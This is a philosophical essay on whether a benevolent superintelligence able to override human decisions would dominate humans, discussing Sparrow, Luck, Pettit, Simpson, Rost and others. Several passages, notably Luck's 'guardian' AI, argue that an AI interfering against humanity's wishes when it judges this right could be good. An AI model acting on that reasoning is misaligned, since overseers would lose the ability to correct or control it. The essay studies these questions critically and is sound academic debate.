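Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, replies in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that it matters a good deal whether Sparrow is right, because Sparrow is describing the best case. Luck compares building a superintelligence with boarding a plane. Most of us board planes even though they sometimes crash, because we will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking, with everyone released after a traumatic few days, we would stay at home without asking about the odds. So if Sparrow is right that life under a friendly superintelligence would be bad, we can decide against building one without estimating any probabilities, provided the alternatives aren't worse.

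Luck sets out Sparrow's argument like this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. If we should not want that, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. Therefore, we should not want one to exist.

Premise 3 rests on two further claims. Anyone who doesn't want to live under domination should not want anything to be able to interfere arbitrarily in our choices (5), and a friendly superintelligence could do so (6). Luck doesn't dispute that a superintelligence would be able to interfere, but he asks whether its friendliness might keep that interference from being arbitrary. He tests this by substituting God for the superintelligence.

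### The parallel argument about God

The comparison has some basis, since philosophers of religion have been thinking about agents far more powerful and intelligent than humans for well over a thousand years. Luck's God needs only as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly superintelligence. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of a God who is omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a God must also be good, since he knows which action is best and no irrational influence can turn him away from it. Luck leaves open whether this God has ever intervened in the world or ever will, because the argument requires only that he could. If he never intervenes, he is very like the successors.

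Luck then checks whether Sparrow's reasons carry over:

- God would interfere only with good intentions, but so would the benevolent dictator.
- God might consult us before sending a flood, but we could not remove him if we disagreed.
- We could not look God in the eye as an equal, so the relationship fails Pettit's eyeball test.
- Sparrow wonders whether an AI that could not form hostile desires would still be an agent. Luck answers that you are (hopefully) incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and you are an agent all the same. God cannot want anything evil, and few people think that this makes him less of an agent.

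Everything that makes the superintelligence our master therefore seems to make God our master too. Someone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should want God not to exist, whether or not she believes he exists. Luck calls this position anti-theism. A *pro-theist*, who wants God to exist, has to reject one of the premises.

A republican who has no wish for God to exist can accept this conclusion. Many believers would agree that God is their master, and people proudly name their sons Abdullah, which means "servant of God". But these believers would deny that having God as a master is a reason to wish he did not exist.

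Luck's reconstruction also leaves it unclear whether "we should not want" means that domination gives us *a* reason not to want something or that we should not want it all things considered. On the first reading, the argument works, but a believer can accept its conclusion and still want God to exist for the sake of justice, eternal life or company. On the second, premise 2 is false, as cases that don't involve God can show. An immigrant who values her freedom, for example, may sensibly take a job that puts her at her employer's mercy because she values her children's education more. So the parallel with God defeats Sparrow only if he thinks that domination settles the matter on its own. Since he allows that we might have to agree to become pets, he probably doesn't think so. If so, he still has to work out how to weigh freedom against everything else.

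### Two futures and optimal freedom

Luck rejects premise 1 instead. He asks us to compare two futures that begin the same way. Humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to invent technologies that change human nature. People become decadent and fearful, and to protect their luxuries they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one.

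Luck compares two futures. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops humanity from doing this. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although its AI dominates us and the first one doesn't. He concludes that we should want to be *optimally* rather than *maximally* free, which means having as much freedom as is compatible with the existence of a dominator who would interfere only when that was right.

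Luck's guardian would not stop every wrong. Luck thinks it would be a mistake to interfere with a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, because the wrong is too small to justify limiting the parent's freedom. But he thinks it would be right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. A guardian that wanted us to be optimally free would have to weigh each wrong against the freedom lost by preventing it.

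Republicans can prefer the guardian's future on republican grounds. Humans who conquer the galaxy dominate the survivors, so the future with the obedient AI contains far more domination. Attacking one's neighbours is also not one of Pettit's basic liberties. Luck has shown that somebody should be able to stop the attack, but not that the same agent should also be able to cancel an election or close a newspaper.

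Suppose people who are still decent pass a law instructing the AI to block any unprovoked attack and leave everything else alone. Like Ulysses, they have arranged for someone to ignore their later requests. The law will protect the aliens only if the people's decadent descendants can't repeal it. But then the descendants live under a power they don't control, so Luck is right that some uncontrolled power may be worth having. This power covers a single kind of act, though, whereas Luck's guardian could interfere with anything, and we would have to trust it to choose well. Luck could answer that nobody could confine a superintelligence to one task. Sparrow thinks so too, and takes it as a reason not to build one.

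Luck finally claims that if a friendly superintelligence were the right kind of agent but still bad, this would not be *because* it left us less free. His example shows only that a loss of freedom can be worth accepting, which is a weaker claim, since one can accept a loss and still regret it. He is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

### Gheaus on parents

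For his other example, Luck quotes the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should have some dominating power over their children. Removing it completely would mean ensuring that no parent could ever get away with using power in ways that don't serve the child's interests. Gheaus thinks this would require sacrificing things that matter more to children, including adequate care and intimacy with their parents. Inspectors in every home, for instance, would protect children from their parents' whims, but few children would thrive under observation.

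Gheaus says parents should maintain the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" they can. Luck thinks this mirrors his idea of optimal freedom, but he says he isn't comparing adult humans to children, who need protection that adults don't.

The example fits the view that domination is a drawback better than Luck's view that domination by the right agent isn't bad. If a good parent's power weren't bad in any way, it would be hard to explain why parents should keep it to a minimum. Unlike the successors' power, a parent's power is also temporary and is restrained by teachers, neighbours and courts, even in the most private families.

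Most importantly, parents use their power. They pull toddlers out of the road, send them to bed and make them go to school, and children would do badly without this. Gheaus's test is whether the weaker party would lose something important under a less dominating arrangement. If the successors never use their power over the reserve, it isn't obvious that the humans would lose anything if the successors gave it up.

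### Successors who would never step in

Luck's guardian is valuable because it would sometimes interfere. Successors who would never override the reserve, whatever it decided, can't offer that benefit. The table compares these successors with the guardian and with an arrangement in which nobody outside the reserve has power over it.

| | Guardian AI | Successors who would never step in | No outside power |
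|---|---|---|---|
| The reserve votes to raise taxes | The vote takes effect | The vote takes effect | The vote takes effect |
| The reserve votes to enslave a minority | The guardian stops it | The vote takes effect | The vote takes effect |
| Does an outside agent dominate the humans? | Yes | Yes | No |

Successors who would never step in leave the reserve as it would have been without them, except that on the republican view they dominate the people who live there. A republican can therefore agree with everything Luck writes about the guardian and still object to these successors. Defenders of the probability view will see almost no reason to prefer either of the last two columns to the other.

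Luck could hardly recommend such successors either. His ideal dominator interferes when interfering is right, which does not describe agents who could prevent slavery without any sacrifice but never would. One might even doubt that they are benevolent, though they might respect self-government too much to override even its worst decisions.

But "reliably never will" could also mean that the successors are willing to stop an atrocity and simply expect that the humans will never vote for one. Suppose the chance that the reserve tries to enslave a minority is 1 in 1,000 per century, and the chance that the successors mistake some ordinary law for an atrocity is 1 in 10,000 per century. The chance of an override would then be only about 1 in 900 per century, but on average the successors would prevent ten atrocities for every ordinary law they wrongly blocked. Luck's argument does apply to these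 successors, because their power is a kind of insurance even if centuries pass without an override.

The successors' abilities could also benefit the humans in ways unrelated to overriding them. Machines that could close a parliament could presumably also deflect an asteroid or keep out a hostile AI. Applying Gheaus's test would then mean asking whether the successors could keep those abilities while giving the humans some control over their use inside the reserve.

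### Machines in a republic and machines above it

Luck also draws on *Republicanism*, where Pettit worried that his recommendations for the state might be an "unattainable wish-list". Pettit wrote that perhaps only creatures with an unattainable cast of mind, "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever," could sustain such a regime. Luck admits that this may be only a rhetorical flourish, but suggests that it works because such creatures, being incorruptible, look like promising candidates for establishing a free state. If so, Pettit's intuition may conflict with Sparrow's.

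The remark is weak evidence for this. The regime Pettit had just described includes checks on the people who run it, so his machine-like creatures would be sustaining a republic under those checks, much like perfect civil servants. Sparrow could welcome them, since he objects to power that nobody can check, not to machines in public office.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram developed the idea of machine officials in 2022. According to Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), they gave three reasons why government by algorithm might dominate people less than government by humans: algorithms have no will and so can't be dominating agents, they remove the need for officials to use discretion, and they don't get tired, hungry or proud. But Sparks and Jayaram also required that citizens have equal influence over the officials who use an algorithm, so that it doesn't just transmit its creators'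 will. None of this shows that the successors would dominate people less, because they have wills and complete discretion and answer to no official.

Hamilton thinks that AI already dominates people, though mainly as the instrument of companies. In one of his examples, a man who wants to surprise his partner with an engagement ring has to shop in a private browser window, in case targeted advertisements on their other devices give him away. He changes his behaviour because of what the algorithms could do, and he has no means of holding them or their developers to account. In a similar debate in *Philosophy & Technology* about AI advisers that adapt to each user, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* responds to Matthieu Queloz's worry that personalisation won't protect users from manipulation by bad actors. In both cases the power belongs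 to people, so Hamilton can recommend ways of making those people accountable, whereas nobody would hold power through the successors.

### When reforming institutions doesn't help

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply that Luck's idea of being rightly dominated is highly problematic if we understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. Ignorance would make matters worse because Luck wants an agent that interferes only for the right reasons, and people who can't follow its thinking can't find out what its reasons are. But understanding wouldn't be enough, since people might see exactly why the superintelligence was about to override them and still be unable to prevent it.

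In the preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, asks what would happen if people tried to build in the checks that republicans want. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as verifying treaty compliance. A constitution restricts it to that role, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. Formally, these humans have much more control than the people of the reserve.

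Rost then tests this arrangement against six requirements from political theory and AI safety research, one of which is non-domination. He finds four failures that come from the gap in capability and would persist however people set the arrangement up. Better institutional design might fix two of them. He thinks the other two call for new theory: citizens could not follow the superintelligence's justifications, and it would dominate them. When an institution dominates people, republicans usually recommend reforming it, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost argues that where the gap in capability is itself the source of domination, "this prescription loses its target." A right to override the superintelligence does little for humans who lack the practical ability to use it.

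He explains the difficulty by comparing a superintelligence with a central bank. A central bank may be secretive, but it must answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace its leaders. If one check is weak, the others can make up for it, but they all depend on somebody outside the bank being able to judge whether it is doing its job. If nobody can judge the superintelligence's work, all the checks fail together.

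Rost considers the objection that his result is circular. His requirements presuppose people who can understand and contest their rulers, but he applies them to a ruler he has defined as beyond their understanding. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same requirements, so he hasn't rigged them to fail everything. But this doesn't show that a superintelligence had any chance of meeting them. Sparrow is open to the same objection. If domination is power that its subjects can't check, and humans by assumption can't check a superintelligence, then it dominates them by definition. Luck and the defenders of the probability view can grant this and still ask how much it matters.

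A large gap in capability doesn't always make control impossible, though. A frail old man can't overpower a policeman, but he can take him to court, because other people will act on his complaint. Rost accordingly suggests that any workable arrangement would need several AI systems that check one another. Such checks would help the reserve only if they were accountable to the humans. Requiring two rival groups of successors to agree to an override would make one even less likely, but the humans would still have no say in it. They would come nearer to having control if a court of successors had to hear any human's complaint and the other successors enforced its rulings. The humans would then depend on the other successors continuing to obey the court, much as the old man's court can protect him only as long as the police and the army choose to obey it.

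## Whether possible interference would make everyone unfree

Presidents and billionaires depend on other people's cooperation for their safety as much as the old man in court does. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) argues that republicans must therefore call everyone unfree, because some group could always band together against any individual. If Simpson is right, the people of the reserve would be unfree even on a planet without the successors, because they could band together against any one of their own.

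### Three masters and one slave

Simpson replaces the kindly master with three masters. None is strong enough to interfere with the slave by herself, but any two could do it together. Suppose one master wants to interfere, but the other two are benevolent and refuse to join her. Simpson thinks that each benevolent master plainly dominates the slave, since he would suffer interference if either of them changed her mind. Oddly, the hostile master does not dominate him, because nothing she can do by herself would affect him.

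Now suppose that all three masters are benevolent. Simpson argues that together they still dominate the slave. Two of them would now have to turn against him, instead of one, before he faced interference, but republicans say that a low chance of interference doesn't make anyone free. The slave also still has reason to stay in his masters' favor, and Pettit treats the need for ingratiation as a sign of unfreedom.

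Simpson supports this verdict with a more realistic case. A young Dalit, a member of the group that upper-caste Indians used to call untouchable, draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker. But an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to join him in an attack, and the young man's safety depends on whether any bystander agrees. Suppose that every villager later comes to reject the caste system, and the Dalit draws his water without thinking about danger. Only the villagers' beliefs have changed. For Pettit, moral conviction is no better a safeguard than benevolence, because a powerful person could act against it, so freedom requires a check from outside that person. By that standard, Simpson concludes, the villagers still dominate the Dalit, as they would even in a society of saints.

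Pettit could answer that domination requires a single agent whose decision settles whether you suffer interference. Kolodny had suggested a test of this kind on the republicans' behalf. An agent has power over you, by this test, if you would suffer interference were that agent to decide to interfere while everyone else's will stayed the same. When all three masters are kind, none of them has power over the slave by this test.

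Simpson thinks the test misses powers that people have only together. Holidaymakers on a beach may be able to save a swimmer by forming a human chain, though none of them could do it alone. Similarly, a president, a minister and a general may be able to launch a nuclear strike only by turning three keys at the same instant. Simpson therefore adds a test for groups: people who could coordinate have the power to interfere if the interference would happen were they all to decide on it together. By this test, the three kind masters have power over the slave.

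Pettit can't easily deny that loosely connected people have joint powers, because he relies on one. In his theory the state protects people from one another, and the people restrain the state, in the last resort by revolution, which nobody can make alone. If loosely connected people have joint powers, they can restrain the state, but they can also overpower any individual. If they don't, nobody can restrain the state, and it dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible either way.

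Simpson also denies that being one of the people makes a citizen safe from them. A gang member may have an equal say in what the gang does, but this won't help him when the others decide to beat him up. Social disapproval isn't enough either, since plenty of thieves put up with it. Somebody has to punish them, and everyone then depends on whoever does the punishing. Simpson remarks that machines might one day protect people unintentionally, but that people can't. The successors are agents, so they would be no better placed than people to do this. He concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's self-restraint, which is why older republicans cared so much about civic virtue.

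### Kolodny's two premises

Kolodny makes a similar charge in *The Pecking Order*, partly to clear the way for his own view that the real evil is inferiority. He ascribes two premises to republicans:

- *Possibilism*: a will dominates you if it can encroach on you, however firmly it is disposed to hold back.
- *Will universality*: "there is no restriction on the sort of will that can dominate", so the will may belong to a state or any other group as well as to a person.

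Kolodny then asks whether you would suffer encroachment if every other will, individual or corporate, were set on it. Presumably you would. A stronger protector doesn't help, since it is another will that might join in. He says the two premises together "close off all avenues of escape".

He also has a shorter argument about the people's power over the state. If the people can restrain the state, they can stop restraining it, and the state will then harm you without their having to attack you themselves.

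### What would-be attackers have to know

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept much of Simpson's argument, including his claim that self-restraint doesn't remove domination. But they deny that people who *might* band together already have the power they would have if they did.

Lovett and Pettit give the example of a woman who jogs through a city park every evening. Any two of the people who live along her route could overpower her, but none of them could do it alone. Suppose, as favourably to Simpson as possible, that two of these neighbours, picked at random, would each gladly attack her with a partner. Lovett and Pettit say that the pair still can't attack her as a team unless each knows that the other wants to, and knows that the other knows it. Both must also know of some plan, such as a time and place to meet. These conditions are hard to meet in a decent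 society, because sounding out your neighbours about a mugging is risky. Most would-be muggers will never find each other, so the jogger has no need to ingratiate herself with every possible pair.

Lovett and Pettit call a group that already meets these conditions a *capable* team. It lacks only the shared wish to interfere, and it dominates people whether or not it ever forms that wish. A merely *potential* team might meet the conditions some day but dominates nobody yet. Lovett and Pettit imagine a Black customer walking into a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of them orders him out, the others will help enforce the order. The group dominates him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace.

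The same reasoning seems to answer the case of the Dalit. While the villagers believe in caste, the angry Brahmin can expect support. Once they have all given up that belief, a villager who wanted to attack the young man could expect to act alone, and perhaps to face the others' anger. The others' loss of that belief is therefore an outside check on each villager. Simpson could answer that nothing restrains the village as a whole, but if the villagers have no way of acting as a whole against the Dalit, it is hard to see what would need restraining.

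The dispute is about whether ignorance takes away a power or only makes people less likely to use it. If you don't know the combination to a safe, you could still press the right numbers, but it would be odd to say that you can open it. Lovett and Pettit seem to be right about random pairs of neighbours in the park. But some groups could easily get the knowledge they lack. Three masters who share a slave could settle everything in one conversation, and Lovett and Pettit concede that he might then have good reason to fear them or defer to them.

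They still deny that the masters dominate him before that conversation, unless the masters already meet the conditions. They say the slave fears that his masters will *acquire* a power over him. They add that the eyeball test only shows whether someone has enough protection against a power that exists. Similarly, the absence of spots shows that a child has recovered from measles only if the child had measles.

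This is consistent, but it weakens one of the main attractions of the republican view, which is that free people don't need to flatter anyone. The slave of three disorganised masters would be wise to flatter all of them, much as he would flatter a single master, yet on this account nobody dominates him. Simpson had already complained in 2017 that replies of this sort separate freedom from the reasons for valuing it, and he returned to the dispute in a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

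### "Possible for" and "possible that"

In his 2026 paper, Pettit generalizes this reply by distinguishing between its being possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you and its being possible *that* such an agent will come into existence, or that an existing agent will gain the means to interfere. For example, a man with a key to your flat can walk in tonight, and it is also possible that somebody will steal a copy of the key next year. You have reason to worry about each in proportion to how likely an intrusion is. But Pettit thinks you can also object that the man with the key has power over you, however unlikely he is to use it. He rejects Kolodny's suggestion that republicans are preoccupied with what happens in merely imaginary worlds, because having power over someone is a fact about the actual world.

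Pettit also applies his requirement that power-holders know about their power to groups. Suppose that the customers in the café would all back one another in throwing someone out, but each thinks the others are tolerant. They have the material means to do it, but in Pettit's view they have no power to interfere until they discover that they would back one another. Kolodny replies that such ignorance is not the kind of outside check that republicans demand, and that the customers would probably find out. Pettit grants that they probably would, but takes this to show only that domination is likely to arise. He thinks the point about outside checks is irrelevant, which is fair, since he treats ignorance as the lack of a power and not as a check on one. But his view makes people's freedom fragile, because one racist joke that got a laugh might be enough to show the customers that they would back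 one another, and so give them the power to interfere.

To answer the charge about the people and the state, Pettit distinguishes two kinds of group:

- A *plan-making* group forms shared judgments and can decide what to do in circumstances that nobody foresaw. His example is a local council.
- A *plan-taking* group has ready plans for a limited number of situations. His example is a team of lifeguards who know what to do when a current carries a swimmer out to sea.

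Groups that adopt plans can also dominate people, but only in matters their plans cover. For example, lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who may swim would dominate the bathers, but that power wouldn't let them close a newspaper.

Pettit thinks the people in a democracy resemble the lifeguards. Laws and customs give them plans for electing representatives, taking officials to court and protesting, but not for picking on a fellow citizen. Similarly, the rules of the road let drivers avoid collisions together but don't enable them to attack cyclists together. Pettit gives the same answer to Kolodny's shorter argument. People who keep the state in check, each expecting the others to do their part, don't thereby have a plan for all stopping at once. Lovett and Pettit add that people with a strong habit of defending their constitution would probably turn on anyone who tried to organise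 a persecution.

This answer is less convincing where the people do have a suitable plan. Swiss voters can amend their constitution by popular vote, and in 2009 they did so to ban new minarets. Pettit could say that a good constitution would not leave the basic liberties of a minority to a majority vote. That would show that a people need not dominate its members, which is enough to defeat Simpson's claim that republican freedom is impossible, but it would leave open how many actual peoples do dominate some of their members.

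### The general with the missiles

Some unlikely threats come from agents who already exist. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order throughout the 1990s, as a hobby. Gaus had never heard of him, and the general never changed any of Gaus's options. Gaus thought it absurd to say that he himself became freer the day the general gave up his missiles. Pettit's distinction doesn't remove this difficulty, because the general has the missiles and knows it, so an attack is possible *for* him.

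Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, considers the answer, suggested by Lovett's definition, that the general has no social relationship with distant strangers. Bryan rejects this because people can depend on someone they don't know about, such as someone who secretly manipulates their options. Bryan instead accepts that the general makes people unfree and argues that this isn't absurd.

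Republicans can still set aside many remote dangers. Bryan excludes natural accidents, which nobody intends, and interference that has no bearing on anyone's standing as a citizen. He also excludes scenarios that would require a different human psychology or different laws of nature. The general is still a threat after these exclusions. Bryan treats such a threat as a *diagnostic* sign of where people lack protection. The general could keep his missiles because states enforced the law badly and nobody kept track of old weapons. Better monitoring, international cooperation and missile defences would all help, and a country that could shoot the missiles down might already have freed its citizens from his power.

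Paul Sagar gives the example of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. It could raise its prices dramatically, and no institution forces it to consider the people who would suffer. Sagar finds it implausible that this mere possibility makes everyone in the world unfree. Here too, Bryan thinks republicans should accept that it does, and should call for much stronger regulation of the world economy.

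On this view most people alive are probably unfree in some respects, which sounds like Simpson's conclusion. But Simpson thinks this unfreedom comes from living among other people and cannot be removed, while Bryan thinks better institutions could remove it. Bryan admits that those institutions might create another problem, because the more protections a global order entrenches, the fewer decisions it leaves to citizens, and republicans think citizens must control whatever governs them.

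The successors are much more like the general than like the jogger's neighbours, since they already have their power and know it. Anyone who agrees with Gaus about the general therefore needs a reason to judge the successors differently. The range of the successors' power is a better candidate than the fact that the humans know about them, since Pettit doesn't think such knowledge matters. The general can kill people but can't steer their choices without revealing himself and making threats, whereas the successors could reverse a single court ruling and leave everything else as it was. This makes their domination more extensive, though on Bryan's view the general would still be a dominator.

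### Neighbours with guns

The philosopher Andreas Schmidt has argued that people with equal power can dominate each other, and his main example is widespread gun ownership. Suppose two neighbours both keep loaded guns. Each could shoot the other tomorrow, and both know it. They don't need to form a team or make a plan, so Lovett and Pettit's reply to Simpson doesn't answer this case.

Guns only make an old problem worse. Simpson quotes Hobbes's remark that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret scheming or by joining with others. Lovett and Pettit answer the worry about people joining together, but their answer doesn't cover a neighbour who could kill someone alone with a kitchen knife.

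Each neighbour's gun checks the other's only if the victim would be able to shoot back, which he can't do if he is shot in his sleep. The main republican protection has to be the law, which deters most people who would like to commit murder, though it doesn't make murder impossible. So if the police are competent, the jogger's neighbours don't dominate her merely because each of them owns a knife. This is reasonable, but almost no amount of deterrence will stop a neighbour who doesn't mind prison.

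The successors are an easier case because the humans can't punish them at all. If the humans acquired a weapon that could destroy the successors, each side might deter the other. But on Schmidt's view, such equal power could leave each side dominating the other.

### Successors who can act only together

The original reserve case doesn't say whether any single successor could override the humans. Suppose there are a thousand benevolent successors, and at least six hundred would have to act together to override anything. On Simpson's test for groups, the successors dominate the humans as long as they could coordinate. If Pettit applied his distinctions to them, his verdict would depend on how they had organised themselves.

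| How the successors are organised | What they can do to the reserve now | Would they dominate the humans on Pettit's account? |
|---|---|---|
| They have a council that can take up any question and act on its decisions | Override any decision | Yes |
| They have no council, only a ready plan for closing the reserve's borders whenever they see fit | Close the borders | Yes, but only in matters that the plan affects |
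| They have no council or plan, but if they all came to want an override, they would know this at once and see how to do it | Override any decision, if they all wished to | Yes, as a capable team |
| They live apart, don't know each other's views and have no plan | Nothing yet | No, although they might come to |

Human conspirators have to find each other, and they risk exposure whenever they approach the wrong person. Successors who could message all their fellows at once would have much less trouble. If they were copies of one system, each might be able to predict what the others wanted without asking. The third row therefore seems to describe a thousand AI systems more naturally than the fourth.

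A thousand copies may also not be a thousand agents. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it uses its representation of its circumstances to pursue a goal reliably as they change. Machines that shared their aims and pooled their information might be a single agent in this sense, as a well-run company is. The humans would then again face a single agent with the power to override them, however many machines there were.

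Successors who were really separate would probably still need some body to settle disputes among themselves. Whether this body dominated the humans would depend on what it could decide. Lovett and Pettit note that a group agent acts only within a certain range, which differs between a church and a tennis club. A committee that only shared out computing time would not yet have power over the reserve, but a parliament that could discuss the reserve next week would already have that power, even if it had never discussed it before.

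Suppose that scattered successors agree on a procedure for overriding the reserve but do not intend to override it. On Pettit's account, the agreement makes the humans unfree, although nothing in their lives has changed. On the probability view, they lose freedom only to the extent that the procedure makes an override more likely. Pettit could reply that a man who buys a gun also gains a power before he uses it. The humans could ask the successors to cancel the procedure, but this would give them very little if the successors could draw it up again in a second. Lovett and Pettit could say that after the cancellation the humans would have some reason for fear without being dominated. But because the successors are reliably benevolent, the humans would have hardly any reason for fear.

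Pettit's condition about knowledge has stranger effects. Suppose the thousand successors run the reserve's pumps, power stations and hospitals, and could together bring the whole place to a standstill, but this has never occurred to any of them. On Pettit's account, they don't dominate the humans. If a resident published an article explaining this power and all the successors read it, the article might make her neighbours unfree.

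The successors could also arrange, more deliberately, to guard against each other. They could divide the means of overriding the reserve so that no group of them could act without help from the rest, and keep a plan ready for stopping anyone who tried to assemble those means. Plotters would then face a real outside check, as a violent villager does when his neighbours would turn on him. The guards would have a plan for protecting the humans but none for overriding them, and in this they would resemble the democratic people in Pettit's theory.

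Whether that would make the humans free depends partly on who has to do the checking, and Lovett and Pettit report that republicans disagree about this. Some hold that the person at risk must exercise the control herself, at least indirectly. Others think it is enough for her allies or well-designed legal constraints to do so. In the second group's view, the guards might be enough. The first group would object that citizens help restrain their state, while no human would have any share in the guards' decisions.

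Pettit could naturally raise that objection, but on his definition only an agent can dominate anyone, and he would have trouble identifying an agent here. No single successor has the power, and the thousand have no plan for using it together. If he answers Simpson by saying that a merely potential team dominates nobody, he may have to accept that these successors don't dominate the humans, although one successor with the same total power would.

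## Whether settled goodwill counts as protection

The thousand successors who guard against one another restrain each other. Nobody restrains a single successor, or a thousand that act as one, so the reserve is safe only because of that successor's character. Most republicans deny that a good character, however settled, protects anyone in the sense that matters for freedom. One way to test this is to keep the chance of interference fixed and change only the reason it is low.

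### Two reserves with the same risk

Suppose there are two reserves, each with a one in a million chance of an override every year. The walled reserve has barriers that its successors can cross only through a freak fault. They want to override something in about one year out of ten, but only one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. The open reserve has no barriers, so any attempt would succeed, but each year there is only a one in a million chance that its successors will want to make one.

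| Chance of an override this year | Walled reserve | Open reserve |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| If the successors came to want one | 1 in 100,000 | Certain |
| If any barriers fell down | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Defenders of the probability view say the residents of both reserves are equally free, because only the top row matters. Republicans say the residents of the walled reserve are much freer, because of the second row. Pettit wants institutions to make interference "inaccessible", which Moen explains as "not within the agent's power" rather than sufficiently improbable. Moen calls protection more robust the less it depends on whether other people would prefer to interfere. By that measure, the barriers protect the walled reserve's residents very well, while the open reserve's residents have no protection at all, because they depend entirely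 on the successors' preference not to interfere.

Republican theorists care about this because they think a free person's decisions shouldn't depend on anyone else's opinion. When someone in the walled reserve opens a school, the successors' opinion of it makes almost no difference. A school in the open reserve is equally safe, but it is safe because the successors don't mind it.

Defenders of the probability view can reply, as they do about fragile goodwill, that the top row already includes the chance of a change of heart. They can also point out that the open reserve in the bottom row is robust against collapsing walls, though not against changing wishes, and ask why only one kind of robustness should make people free.

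Republicans answer that a cracked wall doesn't dominate anyone. While the barriers stand, the successors on the other side may someday gain power over the residents, but they don't have it yet. This is consistent, but it oddly implies that people are freer behind barriers, with neighbours who often want to overrule them, than in the open reserve, with neighbours who almost never do. Many people would rather live in the open reserve. Republicans can accept that, since someone may reasonably prefer good neighbours to a little more freedom.

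Carter's equivalent-judgments thesis would mostly hold for people designing a reserve. In practice nobody certifies that a risk is one in a million, and it is usually easier to inspect a wall than a person's character. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, quote Kramer's remark that the best way to make oppression unlikely is typically to stop anybody from accumulating the power to oppress. The real disagreement appears when the risks are known to be equal and the barriers take labour and materials, as even barriers that restrained only the successors would. If the risk would be the same either way, a defender of the probability view wouldn't give up even one bus route to replace the successors' good character with a wall.

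For the successors to count as unable to cross the barriers, they must also be unable to take them down. If they built the barriers and could open them with a command, the walled reserve is in effect an open one. But successors who cared about the residents' freedom might build barriers that they could never remove. The residents' protection would then have come from the successors' goodwill but would no longer depend on it.

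### The gentle giant and the burglar

Kramer's gentle giant, a powerful recluse, is a human counterpart of the open reserve's successors. He could subdue the whole district, but he wants only to be left alone. Kramer concedes that such people are uncommon and claims only that they are possible.

Republicans often say that people under unused power act by permission. This fits a master who knows what his slave is doing and allows it. It fits the giant less well, because he has never given his neighbours permission for anything, even tacitly, and would probably hide if they asked for it. But Pettit's definition doesn't require the giant to have considered what his neighbours may do. It requires only that he know of his strength, and that his decision would settle the matter if he made one.

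Now suppose that a burglar in the same district would happily break into any house in the street, but stays at home because he is afraid of prison. According to Horder's *Criminal Law and Republican Liberty* (2021), Pettit thinks that the criminal law's traditional concerns are justified mainly because they protect people from domination. So on Pettit's theory, if the police are competent, the burglar doesn't dominate his neighbours, but the harmless giant does.

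This is hard to defend if domination is just the capacity to interfere. The burglar and the giant could both force a door tonight, and both refrain because of their own motives, the burglar from fear and the giant from lack of interest. Critics have therefore accused republicans of inconsistency. If the capacity is enough for domination, the threat of prison can't remove it, because the burglar can still break in. If a reliable motive for holding back removes it, the giant's shyness should count too.

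The best republican reply uses Pettit's account of interference, on which attaching a penalty to an option replaces it with a worse one. The law has replaced the burglar's option of robbing a house and enjoying the proceeds with that of robbing a house and going to prison. This is true regardless of how much he fears prison, so the law has changed what he can do and not merely what he wants. Nobody has changed the giant's options in this way. Moen reports that Pettit and Skinner therefore want to make sure that nobody can interfere with impunity.

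This argument has two weaknesses. First, Moen, following the political theorist Keith Dowding, points out that people often get away with breaking the law, so many burglars do have the option of burgling with impunity. Second, impunity seems to matter more to the burglar than to the householder. Carter and Shnayderman object that someone who stabs you in the back takes away your freedom whether or not he is punished. Pettit can agree that the victim of a punished stabbing has suffered interference, but he would add that she was never at her attacker's mercy as a slave is, because she lived under a system that treated the attack as a crime.

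Republicans could also answer the charge by revising their definition, so that people are unfree when someone can decide at will what the *rules* about interference will be, rather than when someone has the capacity to interfere with them. The burglar can break the rule against burglary but can't repeal it, whereas a master writes the rules of his own household. The new definition fits the reserve well, since the successors could close a newspaper and also declare that they had the authority to close newspapers from then on. It makes the republican position consistent, but it won't persuade Kramer, because the giant could also make himself lord of the district and has no more wish to do that than to steal the silver.

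### Two senses of "could"

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the giant could interfere and that the hostile successors behind the barriers almost certainly couldn't. But "could" has at least two senses. In the conditional sense, an agent could do something if an attempt would succeed. In the fuller sense, it must also be possible for that agent to make the attempt.

The difference usually doesn't matter, because people can come to want almost anything they are able to do, but it does matter with phobias. A man who is terrified of spiders would succeed in picking up a small, harmless one if he tried, since there is nothing wrong with his hands. But if he can't bring himself to try, most of us would say that he can't pick it up. So the conditional sense of "can" doesn't always match what we mean.

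| | Would an attempt succeed? | Could this agent come to make one? |
|---|---|---|
| The kindly master | Yes | Yes, on any bad morning |
| The gentle giant | Yes | Yes, though he almost certainly won't |
| A successor whose design makes it unable to want an override | Yes | No |
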